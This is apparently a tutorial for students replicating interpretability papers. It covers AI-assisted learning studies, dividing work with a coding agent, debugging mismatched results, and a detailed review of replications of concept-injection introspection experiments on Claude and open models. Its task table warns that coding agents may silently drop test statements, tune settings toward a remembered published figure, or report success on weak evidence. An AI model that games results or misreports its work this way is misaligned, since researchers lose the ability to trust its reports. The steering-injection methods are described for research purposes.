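|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
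| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway. Even so, the four people in the last row were both the slowest and the lowest scorers, which is a reason to be wary of pasting every error message into a chat window.

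Balepur and colleagues compared students who built a game with an agent to students who used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Afterwards, the students saw pairs of equivalent snippets and had to pick the one from their own code. The chatbot users were right 96% of the time and the agent users 59%, not far above guessing. The agent users were also worse at explaining what a piece of code was for (63% against 86%). But they did about as well when they had to extend the game without the agent, apparently because their better starting code made up for their weaker understanding. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) also found that students who used AI remembered less of their code. Right after a session, 48% of them could accurately recall a line of it, compared with 85% of those who had worked without AI.

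Other studies found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI gained about a quarter more from a study session than those without it, and some of the benefit remained a week later. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers. Among newer users who reached a major contest that bans AI, those whose practice had come to look more AI-assisted tended to do better. Yao's explanation is that qualifying for the contest had already excluded people who let AI do their practice for them.

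Two trials described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) suggest why the results differ. In the first, about a thousand school students practised mathematics. Those with a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. In the second, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect. People seem to learn when they do the work and the AI comments on it. A study in *AI Cosmos* (2026) supports this. People learning algorithms gained most with a system that would not give complete solutions but let them run and debug their own code, though the researchers were testing their own system and each group had fewer than 20 people.

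None of these tasks is very close to a replication. The Trio study is the closest, because a first replication also involves learning an unfamiliar library, but its session took only about an hour. None of the coding studies tested whether people could tell if an experimental result supported a claim, which is what a replicator most needs to learn. Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are far behind the agents of late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, because the user does not have to think of questions. That seems likely, but nobody has shown it for a project lasting several days.

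### Dividing up the truth probe

The table applies this evidence to the student's project.

| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Installing software and downloading models | Agent | Failures are obvious, and the work teaches little about interpretability |
| Running the authors' script on ten statements | Agent | Agents are good at reruns, and the output gives her values to compare with |
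| Repeating finished code for every layer, seed and shuffle | Agent | She already has one correct run to check it against |
| Drawing plots | Agent | She can compare a few points with the saved numbers |
| Loading and splitting the statements | Agent, and she checks every line | Missing rows or a careless split change the score without causing an error |
| Saving activations | Agent, and she checks every line | The wrong layer or position still produces believable numbers |
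| Calculating accuracy | Agent, and she checks every line | An agent may quietly use only some of the test statements |
| Writing the plan and setting the pass mark | Student | An agent that remembers the published 96% may choose settings that reach it |
| Computing the direction and the scores | Student | This is the technique she wants to learn, and it takes about ten lines |
| Finding the first explanation for a mismatch | Student | Debugging is where AI users lost most in the Trio study |
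| Reading the misclassified statements and writing the conclusion | Student | Agents often report success on weak evidence |

She should write her ten lines before the agent writes its own. She can then open a fresh session, give the agent her plan without the published result, and ask for a second implementation. The agent may have been trained on the 96% result anyway, so she should compare the scores for all 354 test statements instead of the two accuracies. Two scripts that each get 35 statements wrong have the same accuracy but could disagree about as many as 70 statements. If the scores match, a slip in her arithmetic is unlikely, though a mistake in the saved activations could still affect both scripts. Because she wrote the key part by hand, she also doesn't need the re-implementation that Nanda recommends.

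When she is stuck on a bug, she can work on it alone for an hour, then ask the agent for possible causes and test them herself. She can also ask it to quiz her on the code. The best questions are probably about what each line is for, because the two groups in the web-game study differed on those. They did not differ on questions about what would happen if a line changed, perhaps because those questions were too easy. A harder test is to write the scoring function again from memory the next morning.

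A student who has already trained a dozen probes can give the agent the ten lines too, and spend the time she saves on the extension. She should still write the plan and the conclusion herself, and run the agent's code before believing its report. If the project is part of an application, she needs to check the mentor's rules on AI-written work before she starts.

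## Finding out why the result does not match

A replication can give the wrong number even when a coding agent wrote most of it. In the formality example, the student's own script produced 45 formal replies out of 100, but the paper reported 80. She can think of a dozen possible causes and does not know where to start.

Ideally she would estimate the chance that each check will find the problem, divide it by the time the check takes, and start with the check that scores highest. Suppose that reading through the prompts takes ten minutes and has a 20% chance of revealing the mistake, while trying every layer takes five hours and has a 40% chance. If she reads the prompts first, she will spend 250 minutes on average, because a fifth of the time she can skip the long check. If she tries the layers first, she will spend an average of 306 minutes. She can seldom estimate the chances this well,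 but she knows roughly how long each check takes, so working from the quickest check to the slowest is a sensible substitute.

### The checking order

If the authors released their code, she should run it next to hers on the same ten prompts, with random sampling off, and look for the first value that differs. She should compare the tokens, the length of the steering vector, and the activation at layer 12 before and after adding the vector. In the formality example, this exposes the doubled strength within minutes. If their code had also given 45, she would look for a cause that both scripts share, such as a newer software library or a different version of the model.

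The next step is a positive control that tests the whole pipeline. She could inject the vector at ten times the paper's strength, which should turn the replies into nonsense. If the replies don't change at all, her code is not altering the activations. This step also includes testing the judging model on replies she has labelled. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether models can report changes to their own activations, used a more thorough control. It first tried its pipeline on a model specially trained to report such changes. The model's scores with and without a change were about five standard deviations apart, so the pipeline could clearly detect the ability when it was present.

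She should then read the full prompt as the model receives it and at least twenty complete replies. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, the blogger vgel describes finding a mistake in the prompt while debugging. The prompt told the model that a concept was hidden between brackets in one message, but the code had injected it throughout two messages. The model's probability of reporting the injection was 22% with the mistaken prompt and 53% with an accurate one.

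The tokens need a separate check, because a printed prompt can look right when its tokens are wrong. Most tokenisers treat "yes", "Yes" and " yes" with a space in front as different tokens, so a script that looks up the wrong one may record a probability near zero. vgel added up the probabilities of five versions, one of them Chinese. Some libraries also insert the start-of-text token twice.

The first position also causes trouble, because in many models its activation is enormous whatever word is there. Suppose the activation has a length of 5,000 at the first position and 50 at each of the nine others. The average length is 545, so a steering vector half that long would be more than five times as long as a typical activation. Leaving the first position out of any average avoids this problem.

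Layer and position numbers are easy to get wrong by one. A widely used library returns the activations as a list that begins with the embeddings, the model's values before the first layer. Entry 12 is therefore the output of the twelfth layer, which is layer 11 in the library's numbering because that starts from 0. To test her indexing, she can change a single activation and see what else changes. Only later layers should differ, and only at that position and the ones after it.

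Steering strength takes longer to check, partly because papers measure it in different units. Some multiply the raw vector by the strength, some first scale the vector to length 1, and some use multiples of the activation's length. If the raw vector has length 20 and the activation has length 50, a strength of 4 adds a vector of length 80, 4 or 200. Once she has converted the units, she can try strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the raw vector. As with the truth probe's layer, she should choose the best one on separate data, because the best of many settings can look good by chance. Even if the vector had no effect and each setting averaged 15 formal replies, the best of 20 settings would typically give about 22.

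### Changing the seed

The difference between 45 and 80 formal replies is too large to be due to chance, since each count has a standard error of only four or five. When the project trains a network, though, chance could well explain a mismatch. Rahtz, for example, succeeded in one of three repeats.

If a correct setup succeeds on a fraction *p* of seeds, the chance that *n* seeds all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

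If a correct setup works on one seed in three, a student who gives up after three failed seeds has a (2/3)³ = 30% chance of abandoning it. She needs eight seeds to bring that chance below 5%. If the setup works half the time, she needs five seeds, and if it works one time in ten, she needs 29.

If she began by thinking her setup was equally likely to be correct or completely broken, three failures should still lower her confidence that it is correct from 50% to 23%. Eight failures would lower it to 4%.

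More seeds also give a broken setup more chances to pass by luck. If it passes on 5% of seeds, at least one of eight seeds will pass 34% of the time. So she should report how many seeds succeeded and compare that with a control, rather than show only the best run.

She should start to doubt the claim only after these checks. She may never find the explanation, and when to stop looking is a separate decision. About half of the Stanford psychology students' replications failed, and many of the students never found out why.

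### A match can be wrong too

Most people stop checking when they get the number they expected, so they catch mistakes that move a result away from the published one and miss those that don't.

The project looked for induction heads in GPT-2 Small. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. Take the sequence A B C D A B C D. When the model reaches the second B, an induction head looks back at the C that followed the first B, which helps the model predict another C. If the repeated block has *N* tokens and positions count from 0, the head at position *q* should attend to position

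q − N + 1.

The newcomer's code measured attention to *q* − *N* instead. At the second B, *q* is 5 and *N* is 4, so the code measured attention to position 1, the first B, when it should have used position 2, the C. A head that attends to the earlier copy of the same token does something different from a head that attends to the token after that copy.

The project's public page nevertheless reported finding all five induction heads that earlier researchers had identified. About two hours later, while explaining the formula for readers, the newcomer noticed that it didn't make sense and went back to the original paper. The automated tests had not caught the mistake because the newcomer had based them on the same misunderstanding.

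With the right formula, the five published heads ranked highest among the model's 144, with scores from 0.81 to 0.93. The next head scored 0.55. When the newcomer switched off the five published heads, the model's error on the repeated half of the sequence rose from 0.71 to 5.31. Switching off five other heads from later layers raised it only to 0.91.

The headline result was "5 of 5" both before and after the correction, so comparing it with the published list could not have revealed the error. A made-up example with a known answer would have revealed it. A head that puts all its attention on the earlier copy of the same token should score 0, but the faulty code would have given it the maximum score. The newcomer later added this test, which takes five minutes to write and is worth having for any scoring function, including one that already gives the right answer.

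### The concept-injection claim

Attempts to replicate a much more ambitious claim ran into nearly every problem on the list. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Claude models could report a change he had made to their activations.

He first built a steering vector for each of 50 words. For "bread", he recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the vector from just before this question until the end of the reply. Another language model counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injected thought, and then named the right concept.

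Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials where nothing was injected, production Claude models reported no injections. Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and found no increase in yes answers. Random vectors worked less well. They had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength in the main experiment, and even then succeeded in only 9 of 100 trials.

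Claude is a closed model, so every outside attempt has been a transfer replication on open models, and a failure could simply mean that those models lack the ability.

### Reproducing the effect and explaining it away

The physicist Victor Godet was new to interpretability when he tried the experiment on Mistral Small, which has 22 billion parameters, and on smaller Qwen and Llama models. He reports in *Introspection or confusion?* (2025) that the effect was easy to reproduce. He asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and told it to answer only yes or no. It always answered no without steering, but sometimes answered yes with steering.

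Then he asked the steered models whether 1 + 1 = 3, and they sometimes answered yes to that too. To measure this more precisely, he subtracted the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes". Logits are the scores that a model computes for each possible next word before turning them into probabilities. As he increased the steering, the difference rose in much the same way for both questions. He concluded that steering just makes a model less sure of any firm no.

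Counting answers can hide this. Suppose the difference starts at −6 for the question about injected thoughts and at −12 for the control question, and the injection adds 5 to both. The probability of "Yes" rises from 0.2% to 27% on the first question but stays below 0.1% on the second. Someone who counts "Yes" answers will see an effect on only the first question, although the injection shifted both equally. Lindsey's control counted answers, so it doesn't rule out this explanation for Claude.

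In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in Llama 3.1 8B. Their detection accuracy reached 97% when they counted any rise in the yes-minus-no difference as a detection. But at that setting the difference rose by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for factual questions whose answer was no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two rises correlated at 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports a similar bias in other small models and warns that larger ones may not have it.

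The bias does not explain everything. Godet had simplified the prompt, injected at only the last token, and used a vector for capital letters. A commenter on his post tried Lindsey's wording and word vectors on two Gemma 2 models. For some concepts, answers to the two questions shifted together, as Godet had found, but for others, answers to the detection question shifted well before answers to the control. In another experimenter's test of 14 open models, the detection question's rise was about the same as the control's on average, but the difference (detection minus control) ranged from about +4 to −3 across individual models.

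Godet then designed a test that a model could not pass just by becoming more likely to say "yes". In *Introspection via localization*, he showed a model five sentences, injected a vector into one of them, and asked it which one. Gemma 3 27B was right 98% of the time at its best layer, compared with 20% for guessing. Godet had not expected this to work and said the result had changed his mind considerably. Hahami and colleagues used ten sentences and got 88% with the same small Llama model that had failed the yes-or-no test.

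These results show that the models can use information about where the injection happened, but perhaps only because the injection makes a sentence stand out. When a commenter asked Qwen 2.5 14B which sentence was abstract, it picked the injected sentence at least as often as when asked which one contained the injected thought. In Godet's own control, asking which sentence the model preferred gave only chance accuracy.

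### A null on a very large model

Another researcher tried Lindsey's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models, and expected to find a weaker version of the effect. The model had no successes in 400 trials with an injection and made no false reports in 80 trials without one. Its replies at low injection strengths were coherent but did not mention the concept, while at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of nonsense. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from the way Anthropic trains Claude.

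The 400 trials tested only 20 combinations of concept, strength and prompt, 20 times each, so they are weaker evidence than they sound. If just one combination had worked 20% of the time, as with Claude, its 20 trials would almost certainly have included a success. If it had worked 5% of the time, there would have been a 36% chance of all 20 failing. The researcher also used only two concepts, "love" and capital letters, and compressed the model to 8 bits per parameter to save money.

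The choice of layer is probably a bigger problem. The researcher injected at layer 84 of 126, about the same relative depth as Lindsey's best layer, and later also tried layers 70, 90 and 100. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested the same model with 821 concepts at eight layers from 20 to 90. The model reported an injection most often at layer 30, in 31.7% of coherent replies, and least often at layer 70, in 4.3%. It named the right concept 12.9% of the time at layer 30 but only 0.7% at layer 80. At that lower rate, there is about a 6% chance that all 400 trials would fail. The researcher also graded more strictly than Lederman and Mahowald, which makes a null result more likely, so the null is not very surprising.

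The next step is to run the researcher's code at layer 30 with more concepts. If that produces successes, the layer was the problem. If it doesn't, the most likely cause is the compression or the injection code, because Lederman and Mahowald found the effect in the same model.

### A null that passed its checks

The Substack post *Same size, different mind* describes a null result with a different cause. Its author tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and got 0 successes in 216 trials with each. Trials with no injection and with a random vector also gave zero, and the judging model correctly recognised an ideal reply. The author then tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a version trained for programming in which vgel had found signs of the effect, and again got 0 out of 216. This suggests that the earlier failures were not simply due to the models being too small.

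The positive control had tested only the judge, and none of the other checks had tested whether the injection was strong enough. A weak injection and a missing ability both produce zeros, so the controls could not distinguish them. The author found the cause by measuring how far the injection shifted the model's probabilities for its next word. The shift was 0.012 for the concept vector and 0.009 for a random one, so the concept had hardly any effect. The author had taken the injection strength from an earlier project that needed coherent text, and it was 4 to 18 times lower than Lindsey's.

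The author switched to Lindsey's strength of twice the raw vector before looking at any new results, rather than trying strengths until one worked. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B then succeeded in 5 of 216 trials (2.3%), and both controls stayed at zero. Earlier, a judging model's account had run out of credit, and the code had recorded some unread replies as failures. The author changed the code to stop with an error when this happens.

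The post says that the ability depends on how a model was trained rather than on its size, since the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model still scored zero. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence that the injection worked. If the two models had equal success rates, all five successes would fall in the same model about 6% of the time. The author lists luck as a possible explanation.

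### Detection without identification

The injection did affect the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model's answers. The model reported an injected thought in 47% of trials with an injection and in none without, but it never named the right concept. Lindsey's measure requires both the report and the right concept, so a student who recorded only successes would have seen a score of zero.

Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern on a larger scale. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the injected concept. When they stopped steering before the reply began, the model reported injections about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the right word much less often. They conclude that the models can tell that something is unusual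 without knowing what it is. When a model does name the concept, this may just be the usual effect of steering, since a vector for bread makes a model talk about bread.

The prompt also makes a large difference. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B nearly always answered no, even when a concept had been injected. Adding a document arguing that language models can introspect raised its probability of saying yes to an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. In a post about this work, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues report that the model could not name concepts freely but could often pick them from a list of nine. Reading the answer from a late layer, they found that the model gave "programming" a 92% probability when that was the injected concept, but hardly ever identified "cats" or "bread". A student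 who tested only cats and bread would have wrongly concluded that the model could not identify injected concepts.

It is still unclear what the models detect. At one setting, the steered Qwen model said yes 29% of the time when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether it could feel that it had hands, and 16% of the time when they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the rate for injected thoughts, so a bias towards yes does not seem to explain the whole result, though the bias is substantial.

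Another of their controls turned out to be misleading. They asked the steered model whether a different model had received an injection. At some layers it said yes less often than when they asked about itself, which they took as evidence that it had direct access to its own state. But the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt, and the model also said yes less often when they asked about itself in a similarly long prompt. They published the correction and said they had lost confidence in their earlier interpretation. If a control differs from the main experiment in two ways, you can't tell from it which difference changed the result.

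Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition that left the activations unchanged and used a prompt stating that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false reports and a fair number of correct ones, but both often misclassified the odd prompt as an injected thought. Neither model could reliably distinguish the prompt from an injection, even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection under any condition, so it did not reproduce the effect.

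### Which explanation is right

A mismatch has five main explanations apart from chance, and each needs its own experiment.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | Run her script and the authors' on the same ten inputs | The numbers diverge at a particular step |
| A wrong setting | Measure the size of the intervention, then try other layers, strengths and prompts on separate data | The effect appears at another setting and holds on new data |
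| A different model | Run the same code on a model known to show the effect, then search for the best settings on the new model | The known model shows it and the new one doesn't at any setting |
| An artefact in the original | Reproduce the original number, then add a control for which the artefact and the claim predict different results | The control produces the effect too |
| A false claim | Repeat the experiment on the original model with enough trials, using a pipeline that has passed its positive control | The effect does not appear, even with the authors' code |

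Qwen2.5-72B may have scored low because it lacks the ability. The prompt or the measure could also be the cause, since vgel and colleagues found signs of the effect in the same model with a different prompt and a more sensitive measure.

To find out whether a new model differs, a student needs to test her pipeline on a model already known to show the effect. For concept injection, the best candidate is Gemma 3 27B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that it reported injections at a moderate rate, with no false positives, when concepts were injected at layer 37 with strength 4. The code is public. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it does not independently confirm his claim, but the student can still use it to check her pipeline. She needs the version trained for conversation, because the base model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether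 or not there was one.

She should also copy their choice of concepts. Of the 500 they tested, 258 had detection rates below 32%, so if she picked two at random, both would have rates that low about a quarter of the time.

An artefact can be hard to recognise because the original number often reproduces perfectly. Singh and colleagues describe one in another study of introspection. The original researchers sorted sentences into two groups by the model's own activations and found that the model could learn to predict the groups from examples. They took this as evidence that the model could monitor its activations, but Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could predict the groups as well from the sentences' words alone. When they made the groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the larger group. A student who happened to use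 such groups from the start would have got a null result and probably blamed her code.

Better tests can remove some of the doubt in advance. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three models a list of ten words, injected a vector at one word or at none, and had the model answer with a word's label or "none". They read the answer from the logits, which avoided errors from a judge model. They measured injection strength relative to the activation's length, and chose the layer and strength on separate data. Averaged over six sets of labels, the models identified the right word 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. With random vectors of the same length, they did worse than guessing.

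Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in calibration, so their figures describe favourable cases. In trials without an injection, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" 97% of the time when the options were labelled with letters in the usual order, but only 13% of the time when they were labelled with digits in shuffled order. A student who replicated only the shuffled-digit condition could reasonably conclude that the model was guessing.

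Nobody outside Anthropic can run the experiment in the table's last row to check the original claim about Claude. Several teams have found that large open-weight models report injections far more often than they give false alarms, so a result of zero on Claude seems unlikely. Their results also give good reasons to doubt that these reports show a model examining its own thoughts. Someone at Anthropic could test this by publishing the yes-minus-no logits for Lindsey's 20 control questions and adding Singh and colleagues' misleading prompt.

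## Deciding when to abandon a stuck replication

Suppose the formality paper has no released code, and the student's own script still gives 45 formal replies instead of 80. She has used all the debugging time in her plan, two six-hour days. She has checked the prompts, the tokens, the layer numbering and the judging model, and none of them explains the gap. The next check might explain it, so she can always find a reason to continue.

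### The case for stopping early

Nanda advises beginners to change their approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and says they can pick another problem after two or three dead ends. In the longer projects that come later, he recommends changing approach after five hours without learning anything, and seriously considering a change of direction after two days. At the end of each one- to two-week sprint, his default is to move on unless the project looks truly promising.

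He also warns against getting absorbed in one odd result, and suggests setting a timer to go off every hour or two as a reminder to ask whether the work is making progress.

Nanda's limits depend on what she has learned, so she can get the wrong number all afternoon and still be well within them if she shows, for example, that the tokens are right and that the judge can recognise formal replies. But if she tries twenty settings and the count rises from 45 to 52, she has probably learned nothing, because two counts out of 100 can easily differ by seven through chance.

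He also gives the opposite warning, that people who jump between ideas never learn how to get unstuck. The techniques include reading the model's replies and the dataset, changing the prompt, trying another tool, and spending five minutes listing possible explanations. A student can only practise them when she is stuck. Two or three approaches at two hours each take four to six hours, a reasonable minimum before she leaves a project.

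### The case for persisting

Rahtz would never have finished his replication if he had followed these limits. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes a bug that took him a couple of months to find. His program trained two networks on the same video frames, one to play a game and the other, the reward predictor, to score the play. Networks usually train better when their inputs are normalised, or rescaled to a standard scale. Rahtz normalised the frames for the first network but forgot to do so for the second. He also made a mistake in normalising the rewards.

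The obvious measurement, the reward predictor's accuracy, didn't help him because it looked fine. It took him a long time to think of examining the predicted rewards themselves. He found the problem almost by accident, because he stopped to ask why using differences between frames helped so much.

From this, Rahtz concludes that people reproducing a reinforcement learning paper should expect to be stuck for several weeks at a time. In his earlier programming, he could usually follow a clear trail and get unstuck within a couple of days. The replication was more like a mathematical puzzle, where he had to keep trying things until he found the key piece of evidence. He tells readers to trust that they will get through if they pay attention to small details.

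That confidence comes from someone who succeeded. People who spend two months on a bug and never find it are less likely to write about it, so his story shows that persistence can work but not how often it does.

Another of his bugs shows that persisting may not lead to understanding. The reward predictor compared two video clips by passing them through two copies of the same network. He trained it with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, but had let the copies switch off different parts. He noticed this only while tidying the finished code. When he fixed it, training stopped working completely, although the predictor's accuracy looked exactly the same.

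### How much run length explains

Rahtz's longest runs took about ten hours. If he started one every night, he would do 21 runs in three weeks of being stuck and about 60 in two months. A truth probe trains in seconds, so a student who spent five minutes changing the code for each run could do 21 runs in an hour and three quarters and 60 in five hours. These times are close to Nanda's limits of two and five hours, so the two men give similar advice if you count runs instead of time.

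The comparison is rough, since Rahtz sometimes had several runs going at once and didn't start one every night. It also leaves out thinking time, which shorter runs don't reduce. His bug was hard to find partly because he was looking at the wrong measurement, and a student with a fast experiment can do the same. For example, she might centre the activations of her city statements and forget to centre those of the translations. Her accuracy on held-out cities would still look excellent, and she could run the probe hundreds of times without seeing the mistake.

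They also had different goals. Nanda is advising people on throwaway projects, while Rahtz wanted to get one particular paper working. A student who needs the result for her next study has reason to be more patient than one who is practising.

### What happened to second attempts in psychology

*Estimating the replicability of psychology experiments after an initial failure to replicate* (Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 new attempts at experiments that had already failed to replicate once. Five of them (29%) mostly or fully succeeded, but with so few attempts the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 53%.

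Students call such a second attempt a rescue project, and they begin by looking for faults in the first attempt. *Replication of Study 1*, a report on one rescue project, lists three main differences between a memory experiment and its first replication, including that the original had 31 participants and the replication only 12. Another rescue project added questions to check that participants were paying attention. A student who finds a fault like these has something specific to change.

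Repeating the experiment more carefully seems to help less. The Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications suggest that prior failures to replicate were not due to failure to replicate well* describes Many Labs 5, a project that reran studies an earlier project had failed to replicate. The teams revised the procedures on expert advice, put them through peer review, and ran the old and new versions side by side. The typical study had about 1,280 participants, compared with 76 in the original. The revised procedures did not make the findings more likely to replicate.

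The lesson is to try again when she can name a weakness in her first attempt, and to be reluctant when she only has a feeling that it ought to work. The 29% does not estimate the chance that another day of debugging will work, for the same reasons that the Stanford students' 49% does not carry over to interpretability.

### A procedure for stopping

The student should write a stop date on her plan before she starts, next to the pass mark. Telling her mentor the date makes it harder to postpone. For the formality paper, the date could be the end of the second day of debugging. She can allow herself one extra day only if she can write down a specific suspected cause and a run that would test it. If her project trains a network, she should set the limit in runs rather than days, since training a few seeds may take a whole day.

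Halfway through, the researcher checks for progress. It is a good sign if she has ruled out a cause with a test, narrowed the fault to fewer steps, or correctly predicted the result of the last run. A better score is a good sign only if she can explain it, and cleaner code and more plots don't count as progress.

She spends the last half-day doing the checks on her list that she skipped, from quickest to slowest. She should also plot something she has never looked at, since Rahtz found his answer in predicted rewards he had not examined before. Suppose she tries other steering strengths for the first time and finds that twice the paper's strength gives 80 formal replies. This is a strong clue, but she can't be sure of it, because she chose that strength for giving the right answer.

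She should then write to the authors. Debugging can't recover a detail they left out, and such omissions are common. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Transparency in Research* (2024) surveyed 430 professors in India and the United States. Of those who had tried to replicate other people's work, 15% in India and 34% in the United States reported success. Most of those who had only partial success said the main reason was missing information in the paper. They may have been too quick to blame the paper, but the study of 601 computer-systems papers also had more success when its researchers could ask the authors.

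Original authors are also good at spotting mistakes in a replication. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* describes several failures from a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. In each, the original authors noticed a problem with the replication's data. These cases were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

Her message should be short enough for a busy person to answer in a line or two. She can say that she gets 45 at the published strength and 80 at twice that, and ask whether the script might apply the vector twice. She should attach ten prompts with the replies she got and list the model and software versions. An answer may take weeks, so she should start her next project in the meantime. If the answer suggests a particular fix, she can return to the replication for an hour or two to try it.

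The plan should also contain a smaller claim to fall back on, which she has to fix in advance, just as she does the pass mark. For the formality paper, the claim could be that the vector raises the number of formal replies by at least 20 at the published strength. The rise from 15 to 45 meets that threshold and is far too large to be due to chance. Her report should give the missed target first and the smaller result second.

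A smaller claim may be all she needs. Boyce and colleagues studied student replications to estimate how often a student can reproduce a finding well enough to build on it. With a reliable rise of 30 replies, she can still test whether the vector only makes replies longer.

### One decision with numbers

Suppose the last round of checks finds nothing, and she has to choose between a third day of debugging and a day on a new mini-project. *How can we make sound replication decisions* (Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same kind of choice on a larger scale, whether to replicate a finding when time and money are limited.

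She first needs the chance that a third day would find the cause. Suppose that at the start she thought there was an 80% chance that the cause was something she could find by herself, and that if it was, each day of work had a 50% chance of finding it. After *n* days without success, the chance that the next day will succeed is

0.8 × 0.5ⁿ × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.2).

The numerator is the chance that she could find the cause, has missed it for *n* days, and finds it on the next. The denominator is the chance of *n* days without success, whether or not she could ever have found it. Dividing the first by the second gives her chance of finding the cause on the next day after *n* unsuccessful ones, which is 40% for the first day, 33% for the second and 25% for the third. It falls because each unsuccessful day makes it more likely that she can't find the cause.

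Next she needs to compare a third day of debugging with a day on a new mini-project, which she might value at 10 points of learning. If she finds the cause, the day of debugging might be worth 24 points, since she would learn from the mistake and could go on to her extension with a sound setup. If she finds nothing, it might be worth 4, because she still gets some practice. The third day of debugging is then worth 0.25 × 24 + 0.75 × 4 = 9 points on average.

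| Situation | Chance of finding the cause | Average value of debugging | Value of a new project |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 40% | 12.0 | 10 |
| Second day | 33% | 10.7 | 10 |
| Third day, no clue | 25% | 9.0 | 10 |
| Fourth day, no clue | 17% | 7.3 | 10 |
| Third day, with the clue about strength | 60% | 16.0 | 10 |

Debugging is better whenever its chance of success is above 30%. On these figures, she should stop after two days unless she has a clue about what is wrong. If doubling the strength had given 80, she could spend the third day checking whether the paper's other numbers also match at double strength. The 60% in the last row assumes that such a check has a good chance of resolving the problem.

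All of these inputs are guesses except the number of days she has already spent. On the third day, the two options are so close that a small change in the guesses reverses the answer. For example, if installing software would take half of her first day on a new project, that day might be worth only 8 points, and she should keep debugging. When the options are this close, she loses little by choosing wrongly, so she should decide quickly. A clue would make a much bigger difference than any plausible change to the other figures, so the best use of her last few hours is to look for one.

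The two days already spent affect the decision only by lowering the chance of success. She can't get them back by adding a third.

### What to keep

Before abandoning the replication, she should save everything that would be tedious to recreate: the last version of the code, the activations, the exact prompts and replies, and any small tests with known answers. She should also record the code and settings that produced each result. Rahtz valued a cloud service that automatically archived the code, command and output of every run. He pointed out that with version control alone, it is easy to change the code during a run and lose track of which version produced the result.

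The most valuable page is probably a list of the causes she ruled out, with the evidence for each and a note of what she would try first if she came back. Nanda suggests keeping a running document of hypotheses that seem settled and the experiments that settled them. If another student gets stuck on the same paper, or the authors reply in a month, that page will save hours.

### When a failure is worth publishing

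Once her code is fit to share, she can post a note saying that she got 45 where the paper reports 80, provided she calls the difference unexplained. To say that the paper's claim is wrong, she needs much stronger evidence, because readers may believe a mistaken report of failure for years. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* reports that faulty replications remained officially "failed", rather than "invalid" or "inconclusive", even after the original authors responded.

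*A Brief Guide to Evaluate Replications* (LeBel, Cheung et al., 2019) lists six things to consider: how closely the replication followed the original method, what differed, whether the replicators were independent of the original team, whether they shared their methods and data, whether others can reproduce their analysis, and what evidence supports the assumptions behind the test. In interpretability, that evidence includes the positive controls.

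The result also has to conflict with the published one, and a small study's result may not. If she tests ten prompts and gets six formal replies, the true rate could be from about 31% to 83%, so she has not contradicted a published 80%. If she gets 45 out of 100, chance is no longer a reasonable explanation for the difference, but an undocumented setting still is. It would be false to report that the vector doesn't work, since it works at the published strength but has a smaller effect than the paper reports.

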